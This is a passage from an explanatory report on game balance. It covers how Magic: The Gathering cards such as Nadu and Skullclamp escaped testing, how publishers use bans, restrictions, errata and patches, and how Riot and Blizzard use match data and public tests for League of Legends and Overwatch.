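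Majors and the last people at Wizards to review the card missed the interaction. Players found it during the preview season, before the set went on sale, but took longer to build a good deck around it. Early versions were fragile or used Nadu as a backup plan, and until the Pro Tour the deck looked strong but didn't seem to need a ban.

Earlier Nadu decks had finished the game with Thassa's Oracle, which wins for a player who has drawn their whole deck but does little otherwise. The professionals replaced it with a complicated loop that gave them practically unlimited mana and an answer to almost anything the opponent did. According to Cards Realm's *Mark Rosewater shares his thoughts on the Nadu controversy*, Nadu decks won 59% of their matches and took five of the top eight places and the title, and the winning combo could take ten minutes or more to finish.

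The deck did worse online. Majors partly attributes this to the game clock, which left too little time for the loop and led many online players to keep Thassa's Oracle. Designers who watched only the online results would have underestimated the deck. Wizards banned Nadu from Modern on 26 August 2024.

### What the testers missed

Skullclamp and Nadu went wrong in much the same way. Each rewards its owner when something happens to a creature, and in the version testers knew, the owner had little control over when it happened. The first Skullclamp triggered when a creature died, which usually meant waiting for combat or for the opponent to kill it. The first Nadu triggered only when an opponent targeted something. Late changes let the owner cause the event at will, for one mana with Skullclamp and for no mana with Nadu and Shuko.

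A designer could have checked either change by working out the least mana needed to trigger the ability and how often a player could do it. The answer for Skullclamp is in the card's own text. Checking Nadu required remembering older cards, but the danger was well known. Rosewater blames the failure on abilities that cost no mana, which R&D considers broken and has stopped making. Cards with those abilities remain legal in older formats, including the one that *Modern Horizons 3* was designed for.

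The Star City Games columnist says that R&D had a list of effects to watch, including drawing more than two cards at once. Skullclamp would have passed that check because it draws exactly two at a time. A list like this needs to cover what a player can do over a whole turn.

In 2011 Wizards banned Jace, the Mind Sculptor, a planeswalker that R&D had meant to be powerful because its previous three planeswalkers had turned out too weak. Forsythe wrote in Wizards of the Coast's *Standard Bannings Explained* (2011) that Jace's first ability had changed significantly late in development. The testers played very little with the new version and didn't recognise how easily it could finish a game. At a large tournament in Singapore, 88% of the decks that reached the second day had more than one copy of Jace. R&D must have known the risk, because Forsythe had explained Skullclamp seven years earlier.

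The testers already had both Felidar Guardian and Saheeli Rai but missed the combination. They could have started with a much shorter list than the whole format. The Guardian makes another card leave play and come back, and planeswalkers are an obvious group to check because they return with their loyalty restored and can act again. Standard had few planeswalkers at the time, and Saheeli Rai was the one that could copy the Guardian.

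Oko had no partner to search for, so no check of pairs would have exposed it.

### Should Wizards print cards that nobody has tested?

Many players reacted to Nadu by demanding an end to late changes. Rosewater replied that these changes fix far more cards than they break. He gives no count to support this, but it is believable.

That doesn't fully answer the critics, because designers can change a card late and still test it, as they could have done with Skullclamp. A narrower rule would allow late changes but forbid printing any card whose final text nobody had played.

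Rosewater also thinks this is impossible, because there isn't time to test everything. The team tests the cards most likely to matter and gambles on the rest. He is right that nobody can solve a whole format in advance, but the team could have found the problem with Nadu just by noticing that it worked with Shuko. Players noticed this from the preview alone.

The rule would very likely have caught Skullclamp. There was time to test it, and a tester who put it in a deck with small creatures would have seen the problem within a few games. The rule would probably have caught Nadu too, if the testers had used Modern decks. It is unclear whether it would have caught Oko. The testers had probably already played with Felidar Guardian but never together with Saheeli, in which case the rule wouldn't have caught it.

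That is a reasonable use of testing time, but the rule would take too many hours if Wizards applied it to every late change. Suppose twenty cards change after the main tests, and each needs the full fifty-hour check of its pairs. Twelve testers working 20 hours a week would need more than four weeks to complete those 1,000 hours, and every fix would require another test. Most of the work would also be wasted. The Star City Games columnist points out that it hardly matters in tournaments whether a five-mana beast has three toughness or four.

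Wizards could save time by exempting changes that only weaken a card from further testing, but the rule would have to define "weaken" carefully. Cutting a creature's toughness normally weakens it, but that kind of change gave Skullclamp its −1. Exempting a higher mana cost or the removal of a helpful ability would be much safer. Under that rule, Majors could have removed Nadu's troublesome first ability and printed the rest without further testing.

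The result might have been a card that few people wanted. A reader replying to *The Nadu Situation* asked what would have been so bad about that, since players read a weak card once and never look at it again, while a card that is too strong has serious consequences. In a 2003 article that Forsythe quotes, his predecessor Randy Buehler set out the argument that a company could avoid bans forever by always playing safe, but the game would be worse. Neither he nor Forsythe accepted that bans were therefore a sign of Wizards R&D doing its job. Both thought designers should be able to make exciting cards without having to ban them.

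Suppose, for illustration, that one ban does as much harm as a hundred dull cards. If the safe choice is a dull card, an exciting but untested replacement is worth printing only if its chance of needing a ban is below 1%. Rosewater's assurance that mistakes are a small percentage of late changes isn't enough here, because 2% would be too many. But if testers have just discovered that the existing text is broken, a replacement with a 10% chance of needing a ban is a big improvement on a card that will certainly need one. Rosewater's defence therefore works well for emergency repairs, but it is much weaker for Nadu, because Majors already had a harmless card and was trying to make it more appealing.

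Majors doesn't reject risk either. He says his team released two other cards from the set, Ugin's Labyrinth and Chthonian Nightmare, knowing they might go wrong. With Nadu, he didn't know what he was risking. He knew at the time that he didn't fully understand the new text, but went ahead because he wanted to make something "really awesome for somebody". He now recommends defaulting to a design he understands better, which would have stopped the card without a general ban on untested text.

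He also wants every group at Wizards to review a set early enough for the designers to act on the feedback. If the Commander reviewers had raised their worry during the sprint, the contractors could have played with the ability that replaced the old one. Earlier reviews would make untested changes rarer and take less work than retesting every card at the end. They wouldn't have helped with Felidar Guardian, which looked so simple that nobody had a reason to ask for a second opinion.

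## What bans and errata repair, and what their record shows

Once Felidar Guardian was on sale, Wizards of the Coast couldn't take it back, but it could ban the card. Besides bans, errata and balance patches, publishers have the milder option of restricting a card to one copy per deck.

### Choosing which card to ban

A ban works immediately, and nobody has to learn a new rule. It is hardest on the people who bought the card, and it makes other players nervous about buying new cards. Klomparens and Klomparens (2026) wrote in their introduction to that year's first update that they want players to feel confident they can keep using the cards they acquire.

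Banning either half of a combo breaks it, so the designers have to choose which card to ban. In November 2025, Klomparens and colleagues banned Vivi Ornitier and left Agatha's Soul Cauldron alone because they thought Vivi was more likely to cause trouble again. In May 2026 they faced a similar choice in Modern, where most aggressive and medium-speed decks had either adopted the pair of Phlage, Titan of Fire's Fury and Arena of Glory or almost disappeared. They banned Phlage because they liked what Arena of Glory might do with other cards (Klomparens and Klomparens, 2026). Sometimes the designers ban the older card, as when a few new Marvel cards led Wizards to ban Seeker of Skybreak, an old creature, from Pauper, a format for common cards, according to Magic Untapped's *No More Seeker of Skybreak in Pauper* (2026).

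Wizards has also changed which card in a combination it bans. Amalia Benavides Aguirre is a creature that "explores" whenever its owner gains life, and Wildgrowth Walker gives its owner three life whenever a creature explores, so the two repeatedly trigger each other. Wizards banned Amalia in August 2024 from Pioneer, whose card pool is larger than Standard's but smaller than Modern's. In November 2026 it made Amalia legal again and banned Wildgrowth Walker instead (Wizards of the Coast, *Banned and Restricted Announcement*, 2026).

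A ban can also weaken a deck without ending it. Oops, All Spells! is a Legacy deck that puts all of its own cards into the discard pile and wins from there, sometimes on the first turn. Either of two creatures, Undercity Informer or Balustrade Spy, can start the process, and players used four copies of each. Klomparens and Klomparens banned only the Informer, hoping that the deck's fans would keep playing it and that everyone else would face it less often. A seven-card hand from a sixty-card deck has about a 65% chance of including at least one of eight copies, but only about a 40% chance with four. Players can redraw a bad hand, so the deck does better than this in practice, but it will still fail far more often than it did before the ban.

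### Restricting a card to one copy

Restriction goes further by limiting a deck to one copy of a card, which lowers the chance of starting with it to about 12%. Vintage restricts cards that other formats would ban. Engelhard had worried about The Fantasticar in June 2026, and in August Klomparens and Klomparens banned it from Legacy and restricted it in Vintage.

The drawback is that restricting a card makes games depend more on luck. Brawl, an online format that limits every deck to one copy of any card, gives some idea of how much. Mana Drain, which cancels an opponent's spell and gives its owner extra mana, never had a high overall win rate there. But players who had it in their opening hand won 10% more often, according to Klomparens and colleagues, who banned it in November 2025. The overall win rate didn't reflect this effect because in most games players never drew the card.

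Restriction also does little if a player can always find the one copy. In 2020, *Magic*'s designers printed ten cards that guaranteed this.

### Changing the rules: companions

These cards were creatures with an ability called companion. A player whose deck met a certain condition could keep the companion outside the deck and cast it from there once per game. Players normally can't count on drawing any particular card, but a companion was available in every game. The condition for Lurrus of the Dream-Den, for example, only ruled out creatures and other cards that stay in play if they cost more than two mana, and many decks in the older formats already played few of those.

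Lurrus was soon too strong for Vintage, and restricting it to one copy per deck would have been pointless because nobody needed a second. Wizards banned it in May 2020. MTG Wiki's *Banned and restricted cards/Timeline* describes this as the first Vintage ban for a card's strength since 1996.

In June, Wizards changed the companion rule itself. A player now had to pay three mana to move the companion into their hand before casting it for its normal cost. This weakened all ten cards at once and let people keep playing with them. But the printed cards still carried a reminder of the old rule, so anyone who learned the ability by reading the card would play it wrong.

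The new rule worked well enough in Vintage for Wizards to unban Lurrus in February 2021. Five years later, Klomparens and Klomparens still saw Lurrus in a large share of Vintage games, but in decks different enough that they didn't mind. The rule worked less well in other formats. According to MTG Wiki, Lurrus was banned in Modern and Pioneer by March 2022, and two other companions, Yorion and Jegantha, later joined it on Modern's banned list. The rule set the same three-mana requirement for ten different cards in half a dozen formats, and that was too low for some of them.

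Errata to a single card can be more precise. Konami, which publishes *Yu-Gi-Oh!*, forbids some cards and limits others to one or two copies per deck. It has also rewritten some forbidden cards so that it could allow them again. One was Sangan, a monster that fetches another, fairly weak monster from its owner's deck when it leaves the field. The new text stops the player from using the fetched card's effects for the rest of the turn, so players can still find a card for later but can't use its effects to continue a combo immediately.

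### Changing the numbers

Changing a digital card updates every copy. In 2014, Blizzard raised the cost of Leeroy Jenkins, a card in its online game *Hearthstone*, from four mana to five. Leeroy can attack on the turn it arrives, and players had been using it more than once in a turn to kill opponents who still had plenty of health. The change was small for anyone who played Leeroy once, but playing it twice in a turn now took two more mana.

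Wizards does the same in *Magic*'s digital formats. In Historic, an online-only format, Val, Marooned Surveyor formed an endless damage loop with another creature that had a low mana cost. In February 2026 Klomparens and Klomparens raised Val's mana cost from two to four. The loop still exists, but they expected it to be too slow for competitive Historic and Val to remain playable in casual games. A ban could have had the same effect on competitive play, but players who liked Val could no longer have used it in Historic.

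The new number may still be wrong. After Wizards adjusted three cards in Boros Energy, a red and white Historic deck, it was still winning well over 60% of its matches. The designers eventually banned a fourth card.

### Flash and High Tide

Flash is an old two-mana card that lets a player put a creature from their hand into play. The player must then sacrifice the creature unless they pay its normal cost, reduced by two. Even if they don't pay, they still get whatever the creature does when it arrives or dies. Wizards had prevented this with errata that kept the creature out of play unless the player paid. In 2007, it removed the errata while bringing old cards back into line with their printed text.

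By then *Magic* had a new creature, Protean Hulk. It costs seven mana, and when it dies its owner can search their deck for several creatures with lower mana costs and put them into play. With Flash, a player could spend two mana to put the Hulk into play, let it die, and fetch a group of creatures that won the game immediately, sometimes on the first turn. MTG Wiki lists Flash as banned in Legacy that June and restricted in Vintage a year later.

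While the errata was in force, Protean Hulk's designers had no reason to worry about Flash. Removing the errata was like printing a new card into a format with more than a decade of cards it could combine with, so it needed the same kind of check. That check could have started with creatures that do something powerful when they die.

According to MTG Wiki, Commander banned Protean Hulk in 2008, allowed it again in 2017, and banned Flash, the other half of the pair, in 2020.

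Lifting a ban carries the same risk. In March 2025 Wizards allowed High Tide, a card that makes islands produce extra mana, back into Pauper after almost six years. Players soon found a way to produce enormous amounts of mana by repeatedly using a minor card, Psychic Puppetry. Wizards banned High Tide again in November because the deck was strong, took very long turns and wasn't fun to play against. But Gavin Verhey, who wrote about Pauper for Klomparens and colleagues, had told players from the beginning that the unban was a trial. Prophetic Prism, which came back on the same day, caused no trouble.

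### Banning cards before release

The November 2025 update also banned five cards from Historic before anyone could play them there. Historic grows partly as Wizards adds old cards to its online platform, so the designers often know how those cards have performed in other formats.

Daniel Xu, who wrote the part on Historic, gave a reason for every card. Force of Negation can cancel a spell without costing mana, and the format had a guideline against free spells of that kind. Frantic Search and Mystical Tutor mostly help combo decks find what they need. Entomb puts any card its owner chooses into the discard pile, and Historic already had ways to bring a huge creature back from there on the second or third turn. Dark Depths is a land that can become a giant monster almost immediately when combined with another land, Thespian's Stage, and players had several cards that could find both.

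Xu therefore used general guidelines in some cases and looked for known partners in others. The cards' histories made this much easier than judging a new design. MTG Wiki lists earlier bans or restrictions in other formats for every card except Force of Negation, and Dark Depths had been banned in Modern since the format began in 2011.

The guideline soon changed. In February 2026 Xu unbanned Force of Negation after three months, because Historic's threats had become so much stronger than its answers that a free way to stop a combo now looked useful. Xu wrote that the designers would from then on judge each card by its strength and how it plays. He also described the opposite mistake with Crop Rotation, a card that finds lands. The designers left it legal as an experiment, then had to ban it after it revived a combo deck.

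MTG Wiki lists 59 of these pre-bans in Historic from April 2021 to November 2025. Wizards had reversed six of them by February 2026. Nobody has played with the other 53 cards in the format, so their staying banned doesn't show that the bans were right. Xu conceded that some of the free spells still on the list wouldn't be too strong, and said they remained there to keep the format simpler.

Wizards is much less willing to ban cards in advance from older formats such as Legacy and Vintage. Klomparens and Klomparens say the company is reluctant because those formats have many answers and a lot of their players enjoy powerful cards. Players noticed The Fantasticar as soon as they saw the preview, but the designers waited a few weeks and found it in so many different kinds of deck that no single answer would work against all of them.

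The easiest card to ban before release was probably Lutri, one of the companions. It required a deck without duplicates, which Commander already requires, so every deck in the right colours could have had an extra card without changing anything else. The committee that ran Commander banned Lutri as soon as the preview appeared.

In its *Scheduled Banned and Restricted Announcement* (2025), Legend Story Studios, which publishes the card game *Flesh and Blood*, banned six cards from a format that it called extremely healthy, where even the three most popular decks had acceptable win rates. The publisher was evidently willing to act before one deck took over, although the cards had already been released.

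### How often Standard needs a ban

MTG Wiki's timeline goes back to 1994, but it doesn't necessarily show how well Wizards tests its cards. The table counts the cards banned from Standard since 1998, excluding online-only bans. The 2026 figures come from Wizards' announcements.

| Period | Cards banned from Standard |
|---|---|
| 1998–1999 | 10 |
| 2000–2003 | 0 |
| 2004–2005 | 9 |
| 2006–2010 | 0 |
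| 2011 | 2 |
| 2012–2016 | 0 |
| 2017–2020 | 23 |
| 2021–2024 | 7 |
| 2025 | 10 |
| 2026 | 3 |

The bans come in bursts, partly because Wizards often bans several cards to deal with one deck. In March 2005, it banned eight cards, six of them lands, to break up a single artifact deck.

The worst period began in the year Wizards set up Play Design. The nine cards banned by January 2018 shouldn't be counted against the new team, because most of them were on sale or nearly finished before it existed. The other fourteen are harder to excuse, but Wizards was deliberately making Standard stronger at the time. It also became more willing to ban cards, and from 2020 it could announce bans on any Monday.

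In 2023 Wizards of the Coast cut its schedule to one main set of Standard bans a year, with emergency dates after new sets. It also let cards stay in Standard for three years, which gave each card more cards to combine with. No Standard bans followed for over two years. Then, on one day in June 2025, Wizards banned seven cards, three of which cost one mana. It admitted that the larger card pool had made one-mana cards more dangerous than it expected (Klomparens and Klomparens, 2025).

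The next update was not due for 21 weeks. In the meantime, Vivi's deck took over Standard, and fewer people turned up to play it. Wizards brought the update forward by two weeks, but it was still late. Jadine Klomparens said afterwards that more frequent update dates would have let the team fix the problem after two months instead of three, according to Star City Games' *Weekly MTG Stream Reveals Seven Tentative Banned And Restricted Dates In 2026*.

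Wizards therefore planned seven updates for 2026, and CoolStuffInc's *Bans & Unbans Set Several Magic Formats Ablaze* (2026) notes that they match the year's major set releases. Only the August update changed Standard. The October update affected only a competitive version of Brawl, according to Wizards of the Coast's *Banned and Restricted Announcement* (2026) for that month.

One year is too little to show that the new schedule reduced the number of bans, but it did make waiting less risky. In February, decks with Badgermole Cub made up about 40% of the field at a Pro Tour but won less than half of their first-day matches against other decks. In May, a different deck was the most popular and also won slightly less than half. The designers left both decks alone and gave players time to find better answers, knowing they could act within weeks if needed. By August the Cub decks had improved,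 and the designers banned Badgermole Cub.

A deck can look healthy for a long time before one of its cards is banned. In June 2025, Klomparens and Klomparens cited a Modern tournament win by a deck built around Basking Broodscale as a sign that players were still finding new ideas. The creature forms an endless loop with an older card, Blade of the Bloodchief. Seventeen months later, when the deck had become the best in the format, Weinberg (2026) reported the Broodscale ban in *November 30th Banned and Restricted Update*.

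### Why the cards were banned

Wizards published reasons for all thirteen Standard bans in 2025 and 2026. The table sorts the cards by main reason, though several would fit in more than one row.

| Main reason | Cards | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Too strong for its cost, or too hard to answer | Cori-Steel Cutter, Monstrous Rage, Heartfire Hero, Up the Beanstalk, Screaming Nemesis, Badgermole Cub, Stormchaser's Talent, Gran-Gran | 8 |
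| Too strong with particular partners | Vivi Ornitier, Abuelo's Awakening, Proft's Eidetic Memory | 3 |
| Tedious or unpleasant to play against | Hopeless Nightmare, This Town Ain't Big Enough | 2 |
| Changed late in development | None | 0 |

Vivi was the only clear case of testers missing a combo that already existed. The designers had tested Proft's Eidetic Memory before its best partners existed. They knew Abuelo's Awakening, which brings back cards with high mana costs for only four mana, might lead to a combo deck. The card turns whatever it brings back into a creature, and they hoped this would give opponents enough ways to respond.

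Most of the other cards did what they appeared to do, but too well. Screaming Nemesis was a deliberate gamble. The designers wanted to help red decks survive against opponents who had prepared for them, and they made the card so strong that the preparation stopped working. The testers needed a better idea of how strong is too strong, and a more thorough search for combos wouldn't have helped much here.

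Of the thirteen banned cards, only Cori-Steel Cutter, Vivi and Badgermole Cub were central to the three decks that forced Wizards to act. The designers banned the other ten mainly because they feared an old problem would return or the next-best deck would take over. Those ten cards had faults, but several might still be legal if another deck hadn't needed a ban first.

The zero for late changes means very little, because ban announcements explain what a card did to tournaments and usually leave out how it was made. Players learned about the last-minute rewrites of Skullclamp, Oko and Nadu because designers later wrote about them.

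### What a ban list leaves out

Some bans have nothing to do with testing. In June 2020 Wizards banned seven cards for racist or culturally offensive content. It has long banned cards that make players bet cards from their own collections, and in 2024 it banned from its oldest formats a group of cards that use stickers.

A count of Standard bans also leaves out serious mistakes such as Nadu, which was never legal in Standard. It also misses cards that Wizards repairs by changing their numbers instead of banning them. When Wizards banned Cori-Steel Cutter from Standard in June 2025, it only suspended the card in Alchemy, a digital format, and brought back a weaker version in August. A game that made all its repairs this way could have just as many mistakes and an empty ban list.

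The biggest gap in the ban record is the dangerous cards that testers stopped. Suppose three cards from a year's sets need a ban. The testers caught 90% of the dangerous cards if the designers came up with thirty, but only 70% if they came up with ten. The ban list would be the same either way, and a bolder design team with better testers could easily end up with a longer list than a more cautious team with worse ones.

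A ban doesn't show that testers neglected a card. Wizards banned Amped Raptor from Modern in December 2024, even though the designers had rebuilt it in response to the testers' findings.

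## How esports studios use public tests and match data

Unlike a publisher of printed cards, a studio whose whole game is online can change any part of it at short notice and has a record of every match to work from. Riot Games relies on both in *League of Legends*, which it patches about every two weeks. In each match, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base, and every player controls a champion, a character with its own abilities. Before a ranked match, the players choose champions to ban from that match only.

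### From draft to patch

A 2019 post in Riot Games' */dev* series follows a single patch from planning to release. Designers start with medium-sized changes, such as reworked items, that need weeks of testing. Every other day they present proposals to colleagues, who have four minutes to discuss each one before they vote on whether to continue the discussion. The whole team, including engineers and managers, plays the changes twice a day, and a separate group of highly ranked players runs its own tests. Riot also puts upcoming changes on the Public Beta Environment, a test server open to players.

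Designers leave simple changes to a champion's numbers until the end of the cycle so that they can use about five days of match data from the previous patch. They compare every champion with a set of limits, decide which champions to weaken or strengthen, and choose a target. They wanted to raise the mage Syndra's win rate by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, for example, so they gave her a little more mana. Since 2020 the team has also compared its predicted win rates with the actual ones and corrected changes that overshot.

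The predictions can be well off. At the start of the 2026 season, Riot raised the damage of critical hits and adjusted in advance some of the champions who would benefit. *Patch 26.1 Notes* (Cabreros and House, 2026) explains that Riot had to change seven champions one day after release. Aphelios had become one of the strongest champions in the game despite the adjustment, and Riot had held Graves and Tryndamere back too much.

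### Riot's limits for a balanced champion

Riot Games set out its Champion Balance Framework in */dev* (2019) and adjusted it in stages over the next year. Riot's later recap, *Balance Blog Collection*, refers readers to a June 2020 summary of those adjustments, though Riot may have changed the numbers since. Patel's *League of Legends Developers Balance Framework Update* (2020) lists most of the revised limits. The table adds the 2019 lower limits for Average and Skilled play. A champion's presence is the share of matches in which somebody picks or bans it.

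| Group | Too strong | Too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Average (Iron to Gold ranks) | Win rate above 54%, or above 52.5% if players ban it heavily | Win rate below 49% |
| Skilled (Platinum to Diamond III) | Win rate above 53.5%, or above 52% if players ban it heavily | Win rate below 49% |
| Elite (Diamond II and higher) | Win rate above 54%, or above 52.5% if players ban it heavily; or a ban rate above 50% | Presence below 7.5% |
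| Professional | Presence above 95% in one patch, or above 85% over two | Presence below 5% |

The win-rate limit falls gradually as the ban rate rises from the average of about 7% to five times that. Dot Esports' *Riot adjusting framework for how champions are considered overpowered* gives 52.5% as the lowest limit for Skilled play, while Patel gives 52%. It also gives the example of Diana, a champion who was winning 53.7% of matches in Average play early in 2020, with a ban rate of 23%. She counted as too strong under the new limits but would not have under the old ones.

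Riot weakens a champion who is too strong for any one of its four player groups, but its framework calls for strengthening a champion only if they are too weak for all four. Riot accepts, for example, that Amumu does well in Average play but rarely appears in professional matches. It ignores pick rates in Average and Skilled play because some champions, such as Yasuo, are popular however strong they are, and it trusts the choices of the best players more.

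A June 2020 post in Riot Games' */dev* series describes an unexpected weakness in the system. After the 2019 World Championship, there were no professional matches to show which champions needed weakening, so Riot mostly strengthened champions for several patches, and their overall power crept up. Riot tightened the limits and added a safeguard. If more than half of its changes strengthen champions, it also considers weakening the top champion in each position, even one within the limits.

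The same post reports that 98% of champions were strong enough for at least one group, but only 36% were strong enough for professional play, below Riot's goal of 45%. A champion can therefore pass the framework's main test and still rarely appear in the matches that most people watch.

Riot also weakens some champions who are within every limit. It weakened Sona in 2019 because its designers thought the way people were playing her was bad for the game.

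### How many matches it takes

A champion's win rate over a few days is only an estimate of its strength. If the true win rate is p and Riot has data from n matches, the typical error due to luck, called the standard error, is:

standard error = sqrt(p(1 − p)/n)

When a win rate p is near 50%, p(1 − p) is about 0.25. After 100 matches, the standard error of the measured win rate is about sqrt(0.25/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. After 10,000 matches, it is about 0.5 points.

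A champion with a true win rate of 50% has almost a one in five chance of winning at least 55 of 100 matches, which would put it over Riot's 54% limit. After 10,000 matches, a 54% win rate is eight standard errors above average, too far to plausibly be luck. The real standard error is somewhat larger than the usual formula gives because matches aren't fully independent, since one devoted player may account for many of a rare champion's matches.

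Designers who check a whole roster will also see some flukes. *League* had 148 champions in 2020. If all of them were exactly average, about three would still have win rates more than two standard errors above 50% in any one patch. Checking pairs for strong combos produces many more flukes, since 148 champions form 10,878 pairs, and about 250 of those would pass the same test by luck. Each pair also appears in far fewer matches than either champion does.

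Professional play never supplies enough matches to measure win rates reliably. According to an August 2020 post in Riot Games' */dev* series, a patch gets about 200 professional matches at most. Even if a champion appeared in every match, its win rate would have a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so Riot uses presence (how often a champion is picked or banned) instead. Riot had the same difficulty in Elite play and at first relied on ban rates. These caught popular, annoying champions but missed strong champions of types that people seldom ban, according to Dot Esports' *Riot is changing its criteria for how League champs are considered overpowered*. Riot then expanded the Elite group from the top 0.1% of players to the top 0.5%. This gave it five times as many matches and cut the standard error by more than half, enough to make win rates usable. Riot used this evidence to weaken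 Graves before professional teams had adopted him.

Data can settle a question very quickly once a strategy is popular, as two days of online results did for Felidar Guardian.

### Strategies that averages hide

More matches don't help reveal a strategy if few of them contain it. Suppose one in ten of a champion's players has mastered a technique that wins 60% of the time, while everyone else wins 49%. The champion's overall win rate is 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 49 = 50.1%, which is within every limit in the table.

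Riot chooses not to use separate data on experienced players when deciding which champions to weaken, because it doesn't want to punish people for practising. Some champions, such as Katarina, do much better when experienced players use them. Riot expects that if such a champion is too strong, professionals will pick it or elite players will ban it. That is sensible as long as those players have found out how strong it is.

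Professional players often haven't tried a strong strategy. Matthew Leung-Harrison, *League*'s lead gameplay designer, said in Sheep Esports' *Riot Phroxzon* (2026) that many champions are stronger than people assume. Professionals have little time to practise, and a team may spend weeks on a new pick only for opponents to ban it. When G2 paired Kog'Maw with Lulu against Gen.G, Gen.G had no effective counter, although the pair had been playable the whole time. A team that finds such a pairing also has good reason to practise it in private and save it for an important match, so the public data may contain no sign of it until then.

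A late discovery can do a lot of damage at the World Championship because the whole six-week event uses one patch. In 2017 professionals realised how strong Riot had made Ardent Censer, an item that helps a support player's allies attack faster. Riot had changed it at the start of the season and weakened it slightly as a precaution, but the tournament still became a contest over which team could better protect its main damage dealer. Riot now avoids large changes in the months before the championship, which gives it fewer chances to introduce a problem it can't fix in time.

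### Three tanks and three supports in Overwatch

*Overwatch*, Blizzard's team shooting game, had a strategy that was hard to remove even though it was easy to see. Each team's six players chose among damage heroes, tanks with a lot of health, and supports, who mostly heal. In March 2018 Blizzard added Brigitte, a support who was very durable and fought well at close range. An amateur team named GOATS used her in a lineup of three tanks, three supports and no damage heroes. Engadget's *Overwatch League's latest big change is great for viewers* (2019) describes how the lineup, by then also called GOATS, came to dominate the game's top professional league.

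Three supports could heal three tanks so quickly that, in an even match, nobody died until a team used its ultimates, the powerful abilities heroes charge during play. Blizzard Watch's *Baptiste arrives in Overwatch League next month* (2019) lists this among the lineup's main strengths. The lineup could also cancel some enemy ultimates. Both teams often chose nearly the same six heroes and fought long, close-range brawls that viewers found hard to follow.

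Win rates are a poor guide to a strategy that both sides use, because one side wins and the other loses whenever two identical lineups meet. Suppose 80% of teams use a lineup that wins 60% of the time against anything else. Four-fifths of its matches are against itself, so its overall win rate is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 60% = 52%. As more teams adopt the lineup, that rate gets closer to 50%.

Blizzard would also have seen little of GOATS in ordinary matches, because it needed close coordination. Blizzard Watch noted in January 2019 that only professionals and the highest-ranked players used it much.

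That month Blizzard released a patch that weakened several parts of the lineup. Many heroes in the lineup had armor, and the patch cut the damage it blocked from up to 5 points per hit to up to 3 (Over.gg, 2019). The change mattered most for heroes who land many small hits, because a 10-point hit now did 7 points of damage instead of 5, while a 100-point hit did 97 instead of 95. GameSpot's *Overwatch Lunar New Year 2019 Update Patch Outlines Buffs And Nerfs* (2019) lists the other changes. D.Va, a tank, had to wait two seconds instead of one before blocking shots again, the armor that Brigitte gave to allies ran out after 30 seconds, and Reaper, a damage hero who is good against tanks, healed himself faster.

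Players had been trying these changes on Blizzard's public test server since early January. The professional league adopted the patch for the first stage of its 2019 season, but GOATS remained the dominant lineup. Blizzard added a new support hero, weakened another support hero's speed boost, and strengthened Reaper and Mei, another damage hero. None of this removed the lineup's basic advantage, which was that its heroes kept one another alive.

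In late July, Blizzard began requiring every Overwatch team to field two tanks, two supports and two damage heroes, and barred players from switching roles during a map. Teams used all 30 heroes in the Overwatch League's first week under the rule, according to PC Gamer's *Forced role lock is the dramatic change Overwatch League needed* (2019). After winning two of its first 21 matches with its best damage player forced to play tank, the Washington Justice won six of its remaining seven.

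The rule worked, but the game may not have needed it. The Shanghai Dragons, who often played several damage heroes, won the last stage before the rule took effect and beat the league's three strongest teams along the way. Players may have been close to a general answer to the dominant strategy. Jeff Kaplan, the game's director, said that hero changes were already shifting the game and that the rule wasn't aimed at any one strategy. Blizzard had been working on it for more than a year. The rule also banned unusual but harmless lineups, such as four damage heroes, and didn't prevent teams from settling on a new favourite. Engadget already expected one built around two tanks with shields.

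### Bans where no patch was possible

Capcom had no practical way to update *Super Street Fighter II Turbo* after its 1994 arcade release. Akuma could throw fireballs from the air, which the rest of the cast was poorly equipped to handle, so only a ban could deal with him. American organisers found their ban easy to enforce because everyone can see which character is on the screen. The ban also took little away from the game, since Akuma was a hidden extra and the game was good without him.

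Organisers had a much harder time with Meta Knight in *Super Smash Bros. Brawl*, a 2008 Nintendo game that never received a balance patch. He was widely considered the best character, but he was an ordinary member of the cast, many people had spent years learning him, and he could be beaten. Organisers first tried narrower rules, banning a trick that let him stay invisible and untouchable indefinitely. Many also limited how often a player could grab the edge of the stage, where Meta Knight was very hard to hit.

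In 2011 a committee of American organisers voted to ban Meta Knight from events that used its rules, starting the next year. Apex 2012, one of the biggest *Brawl* tournaments, still allowed him, and the ban didn't last. Organisers had not agreed beforehand on how dominant a character had to be to justify a ban, and the committee could not force independent tournaments to follow its decision. Neither problem mattered with Akuma, because he was so dominant that hardly anyone disagreed with banning him.

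### What public tests catch

Riot's long effort to stop lane swaps is a good test of what a public server can do. *League*'s map has three lanes. A team normally sends one player to the top lane, one to the middle, and a pair to the bottom, while the fifth player roams. In a lane swap, the pair goes to the top instead, often to avoid opponents who would beat them early. Almost every match at a major international tournament in 2024 included a lane swap, according to Dot Esports' *That's enough* (2024). Riot's framework didn't help because it measures champions, not where teams send them.

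To discourage lane swapping, Riot first changed how tough the turrets guarding the lanes were and how much gold they gave, but these changes were too weak. In patch notes quoted in *LoL patch 25.05 to make early game lane swapping ‘non-viable’* (Sacco, 2025), the company said it wasn't comfortable offering enough gold to outweigh the benefits of swapping.

In February 2025 it put much harsher rules on the test server. If the game detected a swap early in the match, the offending players got half the normal gold and experience from minions (the small computer-controlled soldiers), and the enemy turret took 95% less damage. These penalties applied until 3:30 in the top lane and 2:15 in the middle lane.

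Dot Esports' *Riot targets dreaded lane-swap with new changes on the PBE* reported that the coach Jakob "YamatoCannon" Mebdi quickly described a way around it. A team could send its damage dealer to the middle lane alone, wait until 2:15, and then have the support join. Before the patch went live on 5 March, Riot blocked this workaround by extending the middle-lane rule to 3:30, though it may have found the problem on its own. It also dealt with edge cases such as deep proxying, in which a player fights minions far behind the enemy's turrets, as esports.gg's *LoL patch 25.05 notes and release date* (2025) reported.

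The test server didn't prevent the rule from mistakenly affecting about 5% of ordinary ranked matches after release, sometimes penalising players who had only made a late raid into enemy territory. Marchoude reports in *The detection time will be adjusted from 3:30 to 3:00* that Riot responded by shortening both periods. The middle-lane period went back to 2:15, which Mebdi had said was too short. By the formula above, a thousand ordinary matches would have been enough to measure a 5% effect to within about 1.4 percentage points. But people visit a test server to try new things, and they may not play there as they would in a ranked match.

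In January 2026 Riot replaced the penalties with quests that reward each player for staying in their assigned lane early on. Like Blizzard, Riot ended up writing the usual team roles into the rules, although a *League* team can still swap lanes if it accepts the disadvantage.

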